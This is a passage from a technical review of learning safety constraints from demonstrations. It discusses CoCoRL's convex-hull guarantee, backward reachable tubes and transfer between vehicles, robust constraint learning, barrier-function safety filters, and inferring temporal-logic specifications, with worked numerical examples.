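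*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) tries to learn more from the demonstrations of one task. The method first learns a model of the dynamics. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, alters the actions slightly and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If an altered run would have earned more reward than the original, the method treats the altered run as a constraint violation.

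This is sound if the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact, since an optimal demonstrator would have taken any better path that was allowed. In the small office, crossing the wet tile would count as a violation because it saves two steps, but using the top row wouldn't because it makes the trip longer. The method therefore looks for rules where the demonstrator passed up a better path, rather than everywhere the demonstrator didn't go.

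In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions the method learned had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, measured as shared area divided by combined area. The average was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also receives data from possibly unsafe policies. A planner that used the learned maps broke the true constraint on 4% to 9% of steps, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. On five simulated robots, average violations were 35% to 97% lower.

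The overlap scores are weak evidence about over-conservatism, however, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that every method marked the same 15% of the maze as forbidden. No method could lose points for forbidding too large an area. The planning test varied the starting position but not the task. *ILCL* (2025) does test learned constraints in new, randomly generated environments, but its constraints are logical formulas.

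### When the task rewards are unknown

All these methods require the demonstrator's reward, except Yang and Sibai's, which uses a controller instead. Lindner and colleagues object that this requirement is often unrealistic. In recordings of traffic, for example, we can see that different drivers respect the same rules, but not where each driver wanted to go or how much each disliked braking. Their method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), infers the shared constraint without these rewards.

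They first ask whether IRL could solve this problem, and prove two negative results with the same example. The example has one state and two actions, and the demonstrator may choose each action at most half the time. The only acceptable policy therefore chooses each action with probability one half.

By Proposition 1, a reward inferred by IRL can have unsafe optimal policies. The 50–50 policy is optimal only if both actions have the same reward. But then always choosing the first action is also optimal, and that breaks the limit on it. No reward can avoid this, because an ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

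The proposition shows that some optimal policies are unsafe, but not that the robot must pick one of them. If the robot keeps the bonus for randomness that many IRL methods assume, it will choose the 50–50 policy when the rewards are equal.

By Proposition 2, one shared penalty may not exist even if the learner knows every task reward. Suppose the first task gives both actions a reward of 1, while the second task gives 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. In both tasks, the demonstrator has to choose each action half the time. In the first task, the shared penalty must be the same for both actions, or one of them would be better. In the second task, the penalty for the second action must be larger by exactly 1, so no fixed penalty works for both tasks.

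Kim and colleagues reply in a footnote that the result doesn't affect their method, because the method scales the cost differently for each task. They are right for these two tasks, since a cost of 1 on the second action works with a multiplier of 0 in the first task and 1 in the second. But a third task that rewards only the first action would need a larger penalty on the first action, and no multiplier of zero or more can produce that penalty from a cost on the second action. The example has two separate limits, and one cost function can't represent both.

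Both propositions concern soft constraints, so they don't rule out a large shared penalty for a hard one.

### Mixtures of safe behaviour

CoCoRL starts from a list of features, which are measurements such as whether the car is speeding. It describes each demonstrator's policy $\pi$ by its feature expectations,

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

the expected discounted total of every feature. The method assumes that each true cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two policies both stay within a budget, then so does any mixture of them, because its expected cost lies between theirs. CoCoRL therefore permits every policy whose feature expectations are a weighted average of the demonstrators'. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrations, the shape that a rubber band would make around them if there were only two features.

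For example, let the two features be the share of driving time spent speeding and the share spent too close to another car. The true limit for each is 20%, but the learner isn't given that number. It observes three drivers.

| Driver | Speeding | Too close |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 0% |

The hull is a triangle whose sloping side corresponds to a cost function that adds the two shares, with a budget of 20%. A new policy that speeds 10% of the time and drives too close 5% of the time is inside the triangle, because its shares are a weighted average of those of A (half), B (a quarter) and C (a quarter). CoCoRL therefore permits it whatever the new destination is.

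A policy with 15% of each also respects both true limits, but its total is 30%, so CoCoRL forbids it. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations that this policy is safe, because all three drivers would also be acceptable if the true rule were that the two shares together must not exceed 20%. Lindner and colleagues prove that, for any policy outside the hull, some set of constraints is consistent with all the demonstrations and forbids that policy. The hull is therefore the largest set of policies that the learner can guarantee to be safe.

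If a fourth driver, D, speeds 20% of the time and drives too close 20% of the time, the triangle becomes a square and matches the true limits. If the learner also assumes that the drivers were optimal for some weighted sum of the features, it can identify some policies as unsafe. Whatever D was maximising, speeding more and driving too close more often would not have made D worse off, and normally would have made D better off, so D must have stopped because of a rule. Other policies remain undecided, such as speeding 25% of the time and driving too close 10% of the time. Lindner and colleagues suggest using these undecided policies to choose which demonstrations to request next, much as Villin and colleagues do for rewards.

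More demonstrations also make the hull more useful. Suppose new rewards are weighted sums of the same features and come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. The best safe policy is always at a corner of the true safe set, and the robot loses reward only if it has never seen a demonstration at that corner. If a corner is best for a share $p$ of rewards, the chance that it is absent from $k$ demonstrations but best for the new reward is $p(1-p)^k$. With four corners, 30 demonstrations keep the total chance below 5%, whatever the shares are. However, the number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of features.

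The safety guarantee requires the demonstrators to be safe, but not optimal. It also assumes that the learner knows their feature expectations. If the learner has to estimate these from a limited number of recorded runs, the guarantee holds only approximately.

### New goals and new traffic

Lindner and colleagues tested transfer in gridworlds and a driving simulator. The gridworlds had 100 tiles, including 20 goals, and limits on how often the robot could visit ten other tiles. In the simulator, a car approached a four-way intersection. The demonstrators could speed in up to 20% of steps, drive too close in 20%, collide in 5% and leave the road in 10%, so a policy that counted as safe could still crash occasionally. The table summarises the transfer results, which the paper mostly reports as plots.

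| What changed | CoCoRL | Reusing the best demonstrated policy | Learned IRL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, new goals | Safe | Same as CoCoRL | Unsafe |
| Gridworld, moves no longer random | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Driving straight on after demonstrations of turns | Safe | Much lower return | Often unsafe |
| Aggressive traffic after defensive traffic | Safe | Unsafe | Often unsafe |

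With new goals in the gridworld, CoCoRL performed exactly as well as the baseline that reuses stored policies, so the learned constraint gave no advantage in this test. The two matched because a weighted sum of features always reaches its maximum at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. The features recorded how often the robot took each action on each tile, so they described each policy completely.

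The driving test is stronger evidence for transfer to a new task. All the demonstrators turned left or right, but the car had to go straight, which no stored policy could do. With around 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL's policies were both safe and rewarding. With fewer, the car sometimes fell back on waiting before the intersection.

The environment tests show that the guarantee can still hold when the dynamics change. If the true costs are the same weighted sums of the same features and the budgets are unchanged, any policy whose feature expectations in the new environment fall inside the old hull is still safe. However, the robot has to measure those expectations in the new environment, and it may have no policy there whose expectations fall inside the hull.

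The gridworld change was easy in this respect, because a robot whose moves no longer go astray can still choose to move randomly, and so can visit the limited tiles as often as any of the demonstrators did. Going from reliable to random moves would have been harder, because the robot might be unable to avoid those tiles as well as before. The traffic change was also harder, since the other cars kept smaller distances, but CoCoRL's policies remained safe there too, over five random seeds.

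The three IRL baselines were weaker than they look, even though one of them was given the demonstrators' true rewards. All three added a fixed penalty to the new task's reward, but for the kind of limits used in both experiments, a suitable fixed penalty may not exist. The baseline that averaged the inferred rewards also relied on the demonstrators' individual goals cancelling out. In the gridworlds, every goal tile had a positive average reward, so the old goals would not have cancelled, and the robot would still have been somewhat drawn to them in the new task.

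In an appendix example without transfer, the version that knew the rewards earned a lot but was unsafe. The other two versions became safe with more demonstrations but earned less than they could have. In the driving simulator, IRL usually avoided crashes but ignored limits that conflicted with the reward, such as the speed limit. It did worse when the task changed, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

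A penalty with a new multiplier for each task would have been a better baseline, and Kim and colleagues' method is essentially that. The two groups published at about the same time, and neither tested the other's method.

### What the hull leaves out

To keep its guarantee, CoCoRL permits nothing outside the hull, even if it is harmless. It may even forbid driving more carefully than the demonstrators. If the learner had seen only drivers A and B, the hull would be the line between them, and a driver who never speeds and never comes too close would be outside it. CoCoRL would forbid this safer driving because it doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer.

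Kim and colleagues argue that the method makes the robot replay old behaviour, so it can't generalise in any meaningful way and might do very badly on a new task. This criticism fits the gridworlds well, but not the car that learned to go straight. The difference is due to the features.

The simulator provides nine features, including one for each of the three possible destinations. For the constraint, Lindner and colleagues used only the four features for speeding, closeness, collisions and leaving the road, which are exactly the four that the true limits refer to. Going straight can produce the same values of these features as turning left or right, so it can fall inside the hull.

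If the hull had included the feature for reaching the road straight ahead, that feature would have been zero in every demonstration. Any policy that reached that road would then have been outside the hull, no matter how many left and right turns were demonstrated. Lindner and colleagues say that the method also works with all nine features, but needs more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to learn that the other features are safe.

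The choice of features therefore determines much of what transfers. With many features, CoCoRL assumes little about the rule but permits little beyond mixtures of the demonstrated behaviour. Using fewer features allows new behaviour, but the guarantee then covers only rules about those features. For example, if the drivers had also been avoiding a cycle lane, the four features would not have recorded it, and a car could have driven in the lane while staying inside the hull.

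## Constraints learned from agile and sluggish vehicles

Lindner and colleagues varied the destination and traffic in their driving tests but kept the same car. A learned constraint may also have to work for a vehicle with weaker brakes or quicker steering. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Mohamad Qadri and colleagues argue that transfer between vehicles is a general problem, because what constraint learning recovers depends on how the demonstrator's vehicle moves.

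### A wall and a stopping distance

Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance $d$ from the wall and its speed $v$, and the only rule is not to hit the wall. The failure set contains the states in which the car has already broken this rule. For every car, these are the states with $d < 0$.

A car that can brake at a rate $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. At 10 m/s, a car with $a = 5$ m/s² needs 10 m, and one with $a = 2.5$ m/s² needs 20 m. If the first car is 9 m from the wall at that speed, it hasn't broken the rule yet, but nothing the driver does will prevent a crash. The states from which failure is unavoidable make up the backward reachable tube:

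$$F = \{d < 0\}, \qquad \text{BRT}_a = \Big\{d < \frac{v^2}{2a}\Big\}.$$

The tube always contains the failure set, and it grows as the brakes get weaker. A car travelling at 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall is outside the tube with the better brakes and inside it with the worse ones.

The general definition also allows for disturbances such as wind. A state is outside the tube only if some way of controlling the vehicle avoids failure whatever the disturbance does. A wind that can push the car towards the wall therefore makes the tube larger.

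### Why safe driving does not reveal the wall

Lemma 4.1 in the paper compares two rules for the same car. Under the first, the driver must stay out of the failure set, and under the second, the driver must stay out of the tube. The lemma states that the best policies are the same under both rules, whatever the driver is trying to achieve. The proof has two steps:

1. A driver who never hits the wall has never been in the tube, because a crash would have followed.
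2. A driver who never enters the tube never hits the wall, because the tube contains the failure set.

The two rules therefore permit the same policies. Even with unlimited demonstrations from a car with $a = 5$, a learner can't tell whether the driver was avoiding the wall or avoiding every state with $d < v^2/10$.

The first step of the proof can fail when there are disturbances. A state is in the tube if the worst possible wind would cause a crash, but the actual wind may be milder. A demonstrator could then drive through part of the tube and come out safely, and the learner would see that those states can be safe. The first step also fails if a recording stops just before the crash.

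The lemma shows that the demonstrations fit both rules, and Theorem 4.2 shows which one an idealised learner returns. This learner has unlimited data and can represent any function of the state. It also gets the usual bonus for randomness, as does the demonstrator. It begins with a constraint that forbids nothing, so its first policy visits every state at least occasionally, including those inside the wall. It then trains a classifier to separate its own states from the demonstrator's. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the frequencies with which the learner and the demonstrator visit state $s$, the best classifier gives the score

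$$\hat c(s) = \log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

The score is about −0.7 for a state where the learner spends 2% of its time and the demonstrator spends 4%. If the demonstrator never visits the state, the score is infinite and the learner treats the state as forbidden. By the lemma, the demonstrator never enters the tube, so every state in it has an infinite score. If the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube, all the other scores are finite, and the forbidden states are exactly those in the tube.

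The theorem gets this full coverage because the demonstrator receives a bonus for randomness, which gives every permitted route some probability. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations of several tasks make it easier, as they did in Kim and colleagues' maze. The learner also gives an infinite score to any safe state that the demonstrators miss, so the tube is the smallest set this idealised learner can return. With limited demonstrations, the learner will usually forbid more than the tube.

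### Two cars and a round obstacle

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to reach a goal without hitting a round obstacle of radius 1. Each car's state was its position and heading. It moved forward at a nominal speed of 0.6, which its controls could raise or lower, and a disturbance could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by up to 1.5 in either direction and turn at up to 1.5 radians per second. For the sluggish car, both limits were 0.7.

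These limits make a large difference near the obstacle. When facing it head-on, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the strongest diagonal push of about 0.85. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so it has to steer away, and a half turn takes it about 4.5 seconds, compared with 2.1 for the agile car.

Demonstrators that knew the obstacle's location provided about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals, split into one training set per car. Qadri and colleagues used Kim and colleagues' multi-task algorithm to train a neural network on each set. Each network took the car's position and heading as input and produced a score between −1 and 1, and they counted states scoring above 0.6 as unsafe. Separately, they computed each car's true tube with a numerical solver on a grid of eight million cells.

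Plots of the learned constraints resemble the computed tubes. The agile car's tube nearly matches the obstacle, while the sluggish car's is larger, and the learned constraints differ in the same way. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They couldn't easily add more tasks because the algorithm has to train a full policy for each one.

They also cite accuracy, precision and recall, averaged over three random seeds, as support for the match with the tubes, but they label the chart as a comparison with the true failure set. Precision is the share of states marked unsafe that really are unsafe. The sluggish car's tube includes states outside the obstacle, so even a perfect copy of it would lose precision when compared with the failure set. The visual resemblance is therefore the main evidence that the algorithm recovered the tubes. Scoring each learned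 constraint against both the tube and the failure set would have been a clearer test.

The result may also explain why earlier researchers assumed the learned set was the failure set. Qadri and colleagues point out that much of the literature uses agile systems, for which the two sets are almost the same.

### Moving the constraint to another car

Qadri and colleagues base their claim about transfer on a comparison of the tubes' sizes, not on training a policy for one car under another car's constraint. They consider three cars that differ only in how strongly they can act. The agile car can always avoid the failure set, so its tube equals that set. The moderate car has a larger tube, and the sluggish car has the largest. The tubes are nested because a more agile car can do everything a less agile one can.

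The wall example illustrates the three directions they discuss. Suppose that at 10 m/s the agile car can stop instantly, the moderate car needs 10 m to stop, and the sluggish car needs 20 m. The table shows where a new car at that speed must start braking to obey a constraint learned from another car.

| Demonstrator | New car | New car's stopping distance | Starts braking at | Prediction in the paper |
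|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agile | Moderate | 10 m | 10 m | No loss |
| Sluggish | Moderate | 10 m | 20 m | Over-conservative |
| Moderate | Sluggish | 20 m | 20 m | Over-conservative |

When the demonstrator has the agile car, the learned constraint is the failure set. By Lemma 4.1, the new car does as well with this constraint as it would with its own learned tube, because avoiding the wall already requires it to brake in time.

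A constraint transferred to a more agile car rules out some states that are safe for that car. Under the sluggish car's constraint, the moderate car may drive at only 7.1 m/s when it is 10 m from the wall, although it could safely drive at 10 m/s. In a forest, the sluggish car's tube might fill a gap between two trees that a more agile car could get through. If that gap is the only way to the goal, no policy can complete the task under the learned constraint.

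The third prediction, that the sluggish car will be too cautious, appears to be mistaken. Qadri and colleagues reason that the sluggish car must avoid the moderate car's tube and every state from which it couldn't help entering that tube. This larger set contains the sluggish car's own tube, from which they infer the excess caution. But the set and the sluggish car's own tube are equal, so the car is no more cautious than it needs to be. The equality follows from the paper's definitions in the same two steps as Lemma 4.1, though the paper doesn't include this argument.

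The failure set $F$ lies inside the moderate car's tube $B_M$, which lies inside the sluggish car's tube $B_S$. If the sluggish car never enters $B_M$, it never enters $F$. If it never enters $F$, it also never enters $B_S$, since failure would follow, and so it never enters $B_M$. Avoiding the moderate car's tube therefore allows the sluggish car the same policies as avoiding the failure set.

The paper's own notation gives the same answer. Let $g(X)$ be the set of states from which the sluggish car can't avoid entering $X$. A larger $X$ can only make $g(X)$ larger, so

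$$B_S = g(F) \subseteq g(B_M) \subseteq g(B_S) = B_S.$$

The last equality holds because the sluggish car's safe set is control-invariant, meaning that from any state outside $B_S$ the car can stay outside it forever.

The moderate car's constraint makes the sluggish car start braking 20 m from the wall, the same distance it needs to avoid hitting the wall. If it starts braking there, its distance from the wall is always $v^2/5$, which is at least the $v^2/10$ that the constraint requires. If it waits until 19 m, it enters the forbidden set 1 m from the wall, still moving at 3.2 m/s.

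So in the paper's idealised setting, transfer causes a loss only when the new car is more agile. More generally, there is no loss if the demonstrator's tube lies inside the new vehicle's tube. With two real vehicles, neither tube may lie inside the other, for instance if one brakes better and the other turns better. The new vehicle is then too cautious in states where it can avoid a crash but the demonstrator couldn't, and also in any state from which it can avoid a crash only by entering one of those states.

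The argument assumes that the learned tube is exact, the budget is zero, and the policy is trained to look ahead under the new car's dynamics. With a positive budget, the two rules are no longer equivalent. A car that enters the tube two seconds before each crash uses up two seconds of the budget before it touches the wall, so the same budget allows fewer crashes than it would if only time in the failure set counted.

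The Ant experiments moved a constraint from a healthy Ant to one that had lost two legs. The damaged Ant is presumably less agile, so this is the favourable direction for transfer. The successes therefore don't show that a constraint learned from a damaged robot would suit a healthy one.

### Recovering the obstacle itself

Qadri and colleagues compare learning a tube to learning a value function instead of a reward. A value function accounts for the consequences of each state, which makes it easier to find a good policy but ties the result to particular dynamics. Likewise, a tube rules out dangerous states well before the robot reaches the wall, which leaves fewer policies to search. This is useful as long as the robot stays the same. The state-action rewards that failed in Fu and colleagues' maze had a similar weakness, because they included the long-term effects of actions in the original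 maze.

The paper suggests two ways to make constraints less dependent on the dynamics, but leaves both for future work. One is to learn a separate constraint from each of several vehicles and forbid only the states that all the constraints forbid. Each vehicle's exact tube contains the failure set, so the intersection of the tubes does too, and it excludes states from which at least one vehicle could avoid failure. A similar remedy for rewards is to learn them from demonstrators with different dynamics.

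If the tubes are nested, however, their intersection is just the most agile vehicle's tube, and the other vehicles add nothing. Varied vehicles help more when their strengths differ. Suppose one car can brake sharply and another can swerve. The first shows that some states near an obstacle are safe because it can stop, and the second shows that others are safe because it can steer around the obstacle. The intersection of their tubes may still be larger than the obstacle, but this does no harm to a new car whose own tube contains that intersection.

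Taking an intersection also changes which errors matter. A harmless state remains forbidden only if every learned constraint forbids it, so differences in coverage tend to correct excessive caution. But a dangerous state is permitted if even one network wrongly marks it as safe. Kim and colleagues tried the average and the maximum when combining networks trained on separate maze tasks, whereas this proposal uses the minimum. In their maze, the minimum would open a passage as soon as one network marked it as safe.

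The other suggestion is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. Qadri and colleagues observe that arguments for transferring rewards often assume such features, while their own constraint networks take the raw state as input. The new vehicle must also be able to match the demonstrator's behaviour on those features.

For example, if the network could read the distance to the wall but not the speed, it couldn't represent either car's tube. If some demonstrators crept up to the wall, every positive distance would appear in the demonstrations, and the network could forbid only the wall itself. If all of them stopped 5 m short, it might learn a 5 m gap. Liu and colleagues warn about fixed gaps in traffic, where the safe distance depends on relative speed, traffic density and weather. A gap learned in one set of conditions may be much too large or dangerously small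 in another.

### Training against an opponent

Before the tube result, researchers had tried to make constraint learning tolerate changes in dynamics. Xu and Liu's *Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) reports that a mismatch between the training and deployment environments can make learned constraints unreliable and lead to unsafe movements. Their algorithm represents the mismatch as an opponent, trains a policy that can cope with the opponent's interference, then adjusts the constraint until that policy matches the demonstrations.

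The idea has a precedent in reward learning. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), an opponent takes control with probability $1-\alpha$ and makes the worst possible move from the current state, so the transition probabilities become

$$T'(s' \mid s, a, b) = \alpha\,T(s' \mid s, a) + (1-\alpha)\,T(s' \mid s, b),$$

where $a$ is the learner's action and $b$ the opponent's. Suppose $\alpha = 0.9$ and the opponent of the car with better brakes can accelerate at 5 m/s². The car's average braking rate falls from 5 to 4, and its stopping distance from 10 m/s rises from 10 m to 12.5 m. A policy trained in this way keeps a larger margin, which protects it if the real brakes are somewhat worse than expected.

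Xu and Liu found unsafe behaviour, whereas Qadri and colleagues worry about excessive caution. An exact tube contains the whole failure set, so a policy that avoids the tube is safe under any dynamics. The unsafe behaviour would therefore have to come from something else, such as errors in the learned constraint, a positive budget, or a policy trained on the wrong dynamics. Training against an opponent most directly addresses the problem of wrong dynamics.

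According to Liu and colleagues, the method performed better than others on three simulated robots whose movements were subject to random, partly random or adversarial noise. The Half-Cheetah and the Ant each had a forbidden region, and a two-legged walker had a limit on its thigh angle. Such noise is a smaller change than a new body. Liu and colleagues add that the method addresses changes in dynamics but not in the task reward, and that nearly all tests of constraint learning so far have been in simulation.

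### Turning the constraint into a safety filter

A learned constraint's dependence on the dynamics can be an advantage when the robot doesn't change. The safety filters that Yang and Sibai train on learned constraints must identify the states from which failure is unavoidable, because a filter that detected only the wall would intervene too late. Yang and Sibai cite the tube result to explain why a learned constraint can supply the right labels.

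Their filter uses a control barrier function $B$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. At each moment, the filter chooses the command closest to the original controller's that satisfies

$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes in state $x$ under command $u$, and $\alpha$ here is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. $B$ may fall quickly while the robot is far from danger, but at the boundary of the safe set it may not fall at all.

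For the car approaching a wall, a suitable function is $B = d - v^2/2a$, the distance that would be left to the wall after the car stopped. If $\alpha(B) = B$ and $u$ is the car's acceleration, the condition becomes $u \le a(B/v - 1)$. For the car with $a = 5$ m/s² travelling at 10 m/s, the filter forbids acceleration 20 m from the wall, requires braking at 2.5 m/s² or more at 15 m, and requires full braking at 10 m.

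Yang and Sibai tested filters of this kind on four simulated systems. The table compares filters trained on labels from the learned constraint with filters trained on the true labels. The car in this test had a fixed speed and could only steer.

| System | Learned labels, collisions | Learned labels, goal reached | True labels, collisions | True labels, goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
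| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but much worse for the quadrotor. Part of that gap came from a shortcut used to save training time. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor crashed in 9.3% of runs and reached its goal in 87.6%.

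The first robot also had no collisions under ROCBF, an older method that labels the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, but it reached its goal in only 9.8% of runs. The learned constraint also forbade some safe areas for this robot, because the demonstrations did not cover the parts of the map farther from the obstacle. The filters were sensitive to the score above which a state counted as unsafe, and Yang and Sibai chose values from 0.3 to 0.6 for different systems.

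They tested each filter only on the system that had supplied its demonstrations. Moving a filter to another system would be riskier than moving a constraint and retraining the policy, as the condition for $B$ shows. Suppose the sluggish car, which can brake at up to 2.5 m/s², uses the filter designed for $a = 5$. At 10 m/s and 20 m from the wall, the car must brake fully to stop in time, but the filter only prevents it from accelerating. By the time the filter requires braking at 2.5 m/s², the car is 15 m away and can no longer stop in time. A newly trained policy could learn to brake earlier, whereas the filter checks only the next command and relies on $B$ to account for everything after it.

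## Logical specifications reused in new gridworlds and new tasks

The safety filter failed on the sluggish car because its function contained another car's stopping distance. A logical formula can leave such details out. "Never hit the wall" specifies only the event to avoid, and each car's planner works out when to brake. A formula should also transfer to new maps, since "avoid lava" applies wherever the lava is.

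Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues made this argument with a small gridworld that members of the group kept using for years. A robot moves between tiles and senses four colours: red for lava, yellow for chargers, blue for water and brown for drying tiles. It must reach a charger without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it must dry off before recharging.

### Adding rewards or joining rules

A person might want to teach the drying rule separately from the rest of the task. Suppose a specification $\varphi$ gives a run $\xi$ the value 1 if the run satisfies it and 0 if not. Two specifications then combine as

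$$(\varphi_A \text{ and } \varphi_B)(\xi) = \min\big(\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi)\big), \qquad (\varphi_A \text{ or } \varphi_B)(\xi) = \max\big(\varphi_A(\xi), \varphi_B(\xi)\big).$$

Under "and", a run scores 1 only if it satisfies both rules, so reaching the charger quickly can't make up for arriving wet.

Adding two learned rewards does allow this kind of trade. Suppose one reward gives 10 for reaching a charger, which ends the run, and another gives −3 for reaching a charger while wet. In any layout, the first on its own sends the robot to a charger, and the second on its own discourages it from recharging wet. Now suppose a wet robot four steps from a charger maximizes the sum of the two, with $\gamma = 0.9$. It can go straight there or by way of a drying tile.

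| Layout | Sum, straight there | Sum, drying first | "And", straight there | "And", drying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: drying route takes 6 steps | 0.9⁴ × 7 = 4.59 | 0.9⁶ × 10 = 5.31 | 0 | 1 |
| New: drying route takes 9 steps | 0.9⁴ × 7 = 4.59 | 0.9⁹ × 10 = 3.87 | 0 | 1 |

The summed reward makes the robot dry off in the old layout but recharge wet in the new one. A penalty of 10 or more would work in both, because recharging wet would never earn anything. But demonstrations of the drying rule alone set only a lower limit on the penalty, and the size needed depends on the other reward.

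Joining rules with "and" causes a different problem when the robot can't satisfy them all. If the new layout has no drying tile, every run by a wet robot scores 0 whether or not it enters the lava. The formula then no longer discourages entering the lava, though a separate penalty for lava still would.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show that even a single learned reward, not summed with another, can fail when the map changes. They removed the water and drying tiles and used maximum entropy IRL to learn a reward for recharging while avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the best path on the original map was safe. After they removed one of the chargers, the best path crossed lava to reach another. At this discount factor, six extra steps reduce the value of reaching a charger to about a tenth, so a short path across lava can easily have a higher value than a long safe one, despite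 the lava penalty.

The reward learner's three inputs were whether the tile was red, whether it was yellow, and whether the robot was wet. Only the wetness bit recorded anything about the past, and it was useless on a map without water. As in Littman and colleagues' example, the learner needed a bit recording whether the robot had already touched lava.

Demonstrations on several maps, like those Villin and colleagues collected, would also have helped. A demonstrator taking the longer route on the second map would have shown that the lava penalty had to be larger.

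However, it is hard to give a reward learner the right history. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer who knows the reward can add whatever memory it requires, but in IRL the reward is not yet known. Adding the entire history is also impractical, because four possible moves give about a million different sequences of ten moves. A search over formulas avoids this problem because each candidate formula determines which memory it needs.

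### Scoring a formula against chance

To infer a formula, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compare two numbers. The first, $p$, is the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula. The second, $q$, is the probability that a robot choosing its actions at random would satisfy it. If $p$ is less than $q$, the formula scores 0. Otherwise, with $n$ demonstrations, it scores

$$\exp\left(n\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]\right).$$

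If every demonstration satisfies the formula, its score is $(1/q)^n$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $q$ is the probability that a robot acting at random satisfies the formula. With five demonstrations, a formula that a random robot satisfies half the time scores 32, and one that it satisfies 1% of the time scores 10 billion. A formula that is always true scores 1. The method can tolerate mistakes in the demonstrations, since the 1% formula still scores about 8 million if one of the five violates it.

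In the experiment, the robot already knew that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and it learned the drying rule from five demonstrations. A small grammar generated 930 candidate formulas from the four colours, including odd ones such as a rule that the robot should be wet before entering lava. The algorithm took about 95 seconds and had to compute $q$ for only 172 candidates. It chose

$$\mathbf{H}\big((\textit{yellow} \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\textit{blue}) \Rightarrow (\neg\textit{blue}\;\mathbf{S}\;\textit{brown})\big).$$

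These operators refer to past steps: $\mathbf{H}$ means "at every step so far", $\mathbf{P}$ means "at least once", and $\mathbf{S}$ means "since". The formula expresses exactly the intended rule, that whenever the robot is on a charger and has been in water, it must have touched a drying tile and stayed out of the water since.

The limited set of candidates contributed a good deal to this success. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that if the same demonstrations satisfy several formulas, each stricter than the last, the strictest scores highest. If the candidates had included every possible rule, the winner would have been "do exactly one of these five runs", which is the logical counterpart of a constraint that forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do. That rule wasn't a candidate because the grammar, although it could express the drying rule, couldn't express a list of complete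 runs.

They didn't test the inferred formula on a new map. They argue that a robot maximising the combined formula must still obey both rules if the layout changes. This follows from the definition of "and", provided that the colour sensor still works and some path satisfies both rules. They didn't run a reward learner on the drying task, so the experiment demonstrates the principle but doesn't measure its advantage over learned rewards.

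The scoring rule also mishandles accidents, because it assumes the demonstrator could foresee when the wind would blow it off course. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia corrected this and tried both versions on a single run in which the robot failed to reach the charger safely. The older version ranked the true task below each of its two parts and below having no task. The newer version rated the true task more than three times as likely as any of those alternatives.

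They then used the newer version to score eight specifications against six demonstrations. One demonstration failed because the robot kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time. The table gives the natural logarithm of each specification's likelihood relative to random behaviour.

| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
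| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The demonstrations are about 160,000 ($e^{12}$) times more likely under the full task than under the next best candidate. But two of the task's three rules score worse on their own than no rule. So a learner may not be able to find the rules one at a time from demonstrations of the whole task, even though separately learned rules are easy to combine.

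### Timed rules in a second task

In *Transfer of Temporal Logic Formulas in Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Topcu (2019) measured how much formulas can reduce the practice needed on a new task. Their robot inferred the formulas from its own trial and error, with no demonstrator.

In the first pair of tasks, the robot has to stay in a green region of a 9×9 grid for a certain time and then reach a yellow region, all within 40 time units. It gets a reward of 100 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails, and it doesn't know where the regions are. The required stay is four time units in the source task and five in the target task, and the regions are in different places.

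The robot first practised each task for 10,000 episodes, succeeding 46 times in the source and 19 times in the target. For each task, an algorithm then looked for a formula that separated the successes from 200 of the failures. In the source it found

$$\Diamond_{[1,15]}\Box_{[0,4]}\,G \;\wedge\; \Diamond_{[21,39]}\,Y.$$

That is, at some time from 1 to 15 the robot enters region $G$ and stays for four time units, and at some time from 21 to 39 it is in region $Y$. The algorithm kept this arrangement of operators and fitted new times and regions to the target runs. Xu and Topcu count two tasks as similar if the resulting formula is accurate enough, whether it uses one copy of the arrangement or several joined by "or".

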